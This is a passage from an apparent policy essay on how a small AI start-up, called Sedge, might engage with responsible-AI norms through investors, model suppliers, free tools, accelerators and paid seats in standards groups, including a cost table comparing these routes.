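Start-ups can get a good deal of free help besides the Frontier Model Forum's briefs and the tools from Nvidia's alliance. Santa Clara University's *Responsible AI Assessment & Benchmark for Venture Capital and AI Companies* offers a self-assessment that gives a company recommendations for its stage of growth. The university uses the combined answers as a benchmark, so if Sedge took the assessment, it would have a very small influence on what counts as normal for a start-up.

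Other tools are for investors. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes a due-diligence toolkit with questions for different industries and stages, including some about a start-up's dependence on its model supplier. If a fund asked Sedge what would happen if the supplier changed its usage policy, Sedge might prepare to use a second supplier before it needed one.

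A company can adopt a norm through the software it uses, without signing an agreement. A free safety filter, for example, applies its developer's decisions about what to block. If the filter treats every mention of an overdose as dangerous, it could block a reply to a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. If the software is open source, Sedge could change the setting and offer the correction to other users, but if the filter runs on the supplier's servers, Sedge can only ask the supplier to change it.

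Nixon argues that practical help is still scarce. He says large technology companies write standards that mainly serve their competitive interests, while non-profits focus on frontier risks and give little guidance on deploying a product. His organisation produces such guidance, so he has an interest in saying it is scarce, but METR's nine elements fit a company like Sedge poorly, which supports his point.

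Accelerators, which give very young companies training and a little money, could reach many founders before they have built anything. There seems to be no published evidence that teaching these founders about AI norms changes what they do. Amnesty's survey suggests the largest accelerators paid little attention to the subject in 2023.

Helping start-ups attend meetings would give them more of a voice than any toolkit would. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google, say joint efforts on AI should remove the barriers of cost, time zones and location for smaller organisations. The EU already subsidises some experts on standards committees. Money solves only part of the problem for a company of ten people, because half of one person's time is 5% of the company's total working time.

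### One company, five routes

The table compares the routes for Sedge. The hours are rough guesses, at $120 an hour except for the nurse's.

| Route | What Sedge has to do | Cost to Sedge | If it refuses | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Forecast risks, plan tests and put one founder in charge | $4,800 for 40 hours | It may lose the investment | How it meets the request, and perhaps the fund's questions |
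| Supplier | Have a nurse check every reply | $25,000 a year | It loses the model | Almost nothing, unless it can change suppliers |
| Copied policy | Adapt four elements and keep to them | $2,880 for 24 hours, plus the promised work | Nothing happens | Its own text |
| Free tools | Take a self-assessment and install a filter | $960 for 8 hours | Nothing happens | Open-source code, if someone has time |
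| Paid seat | Read drafts and attend meetings | 5% of its staff time | Nothing happens | The shared text |

The supplier's clause costs Sedge the most, and Sedge has the least say over it. Sedge also has little reason to contest it alone. If the clause lasts five years, it costs $125,000, while a seat in a group where suppliers discuss their usage rules might cost $160,000 for one year, as in the earlier example, so Sedge would lose money even if it were certain to get the clause changed.

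Paying for the seat could be worthwhile for an investor even if it isn't for any single company. Suppose a fund owns a fifth of each of forty companies that all face the same clause, which costs them a total of $1 million a year. The fund's share of that loss is $200,000 a year, or $1 million over five years, so it would gain from paying for the seat if it had more than a 16% chance of removing the clause. The fund could also send someone who does this work full-time, so that none of the companies would have to give up an engineer.

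RIL planned something similar in 2023, when it said its coalition's work would include recommendations on regulation. But a fund might want the nurse removed to save money, even if patients are safer with her there. It may also own shares in a model supplier, as Andreessen Horowitz does in Mistral AI, which gives it a reason not to press that supplier too hard.
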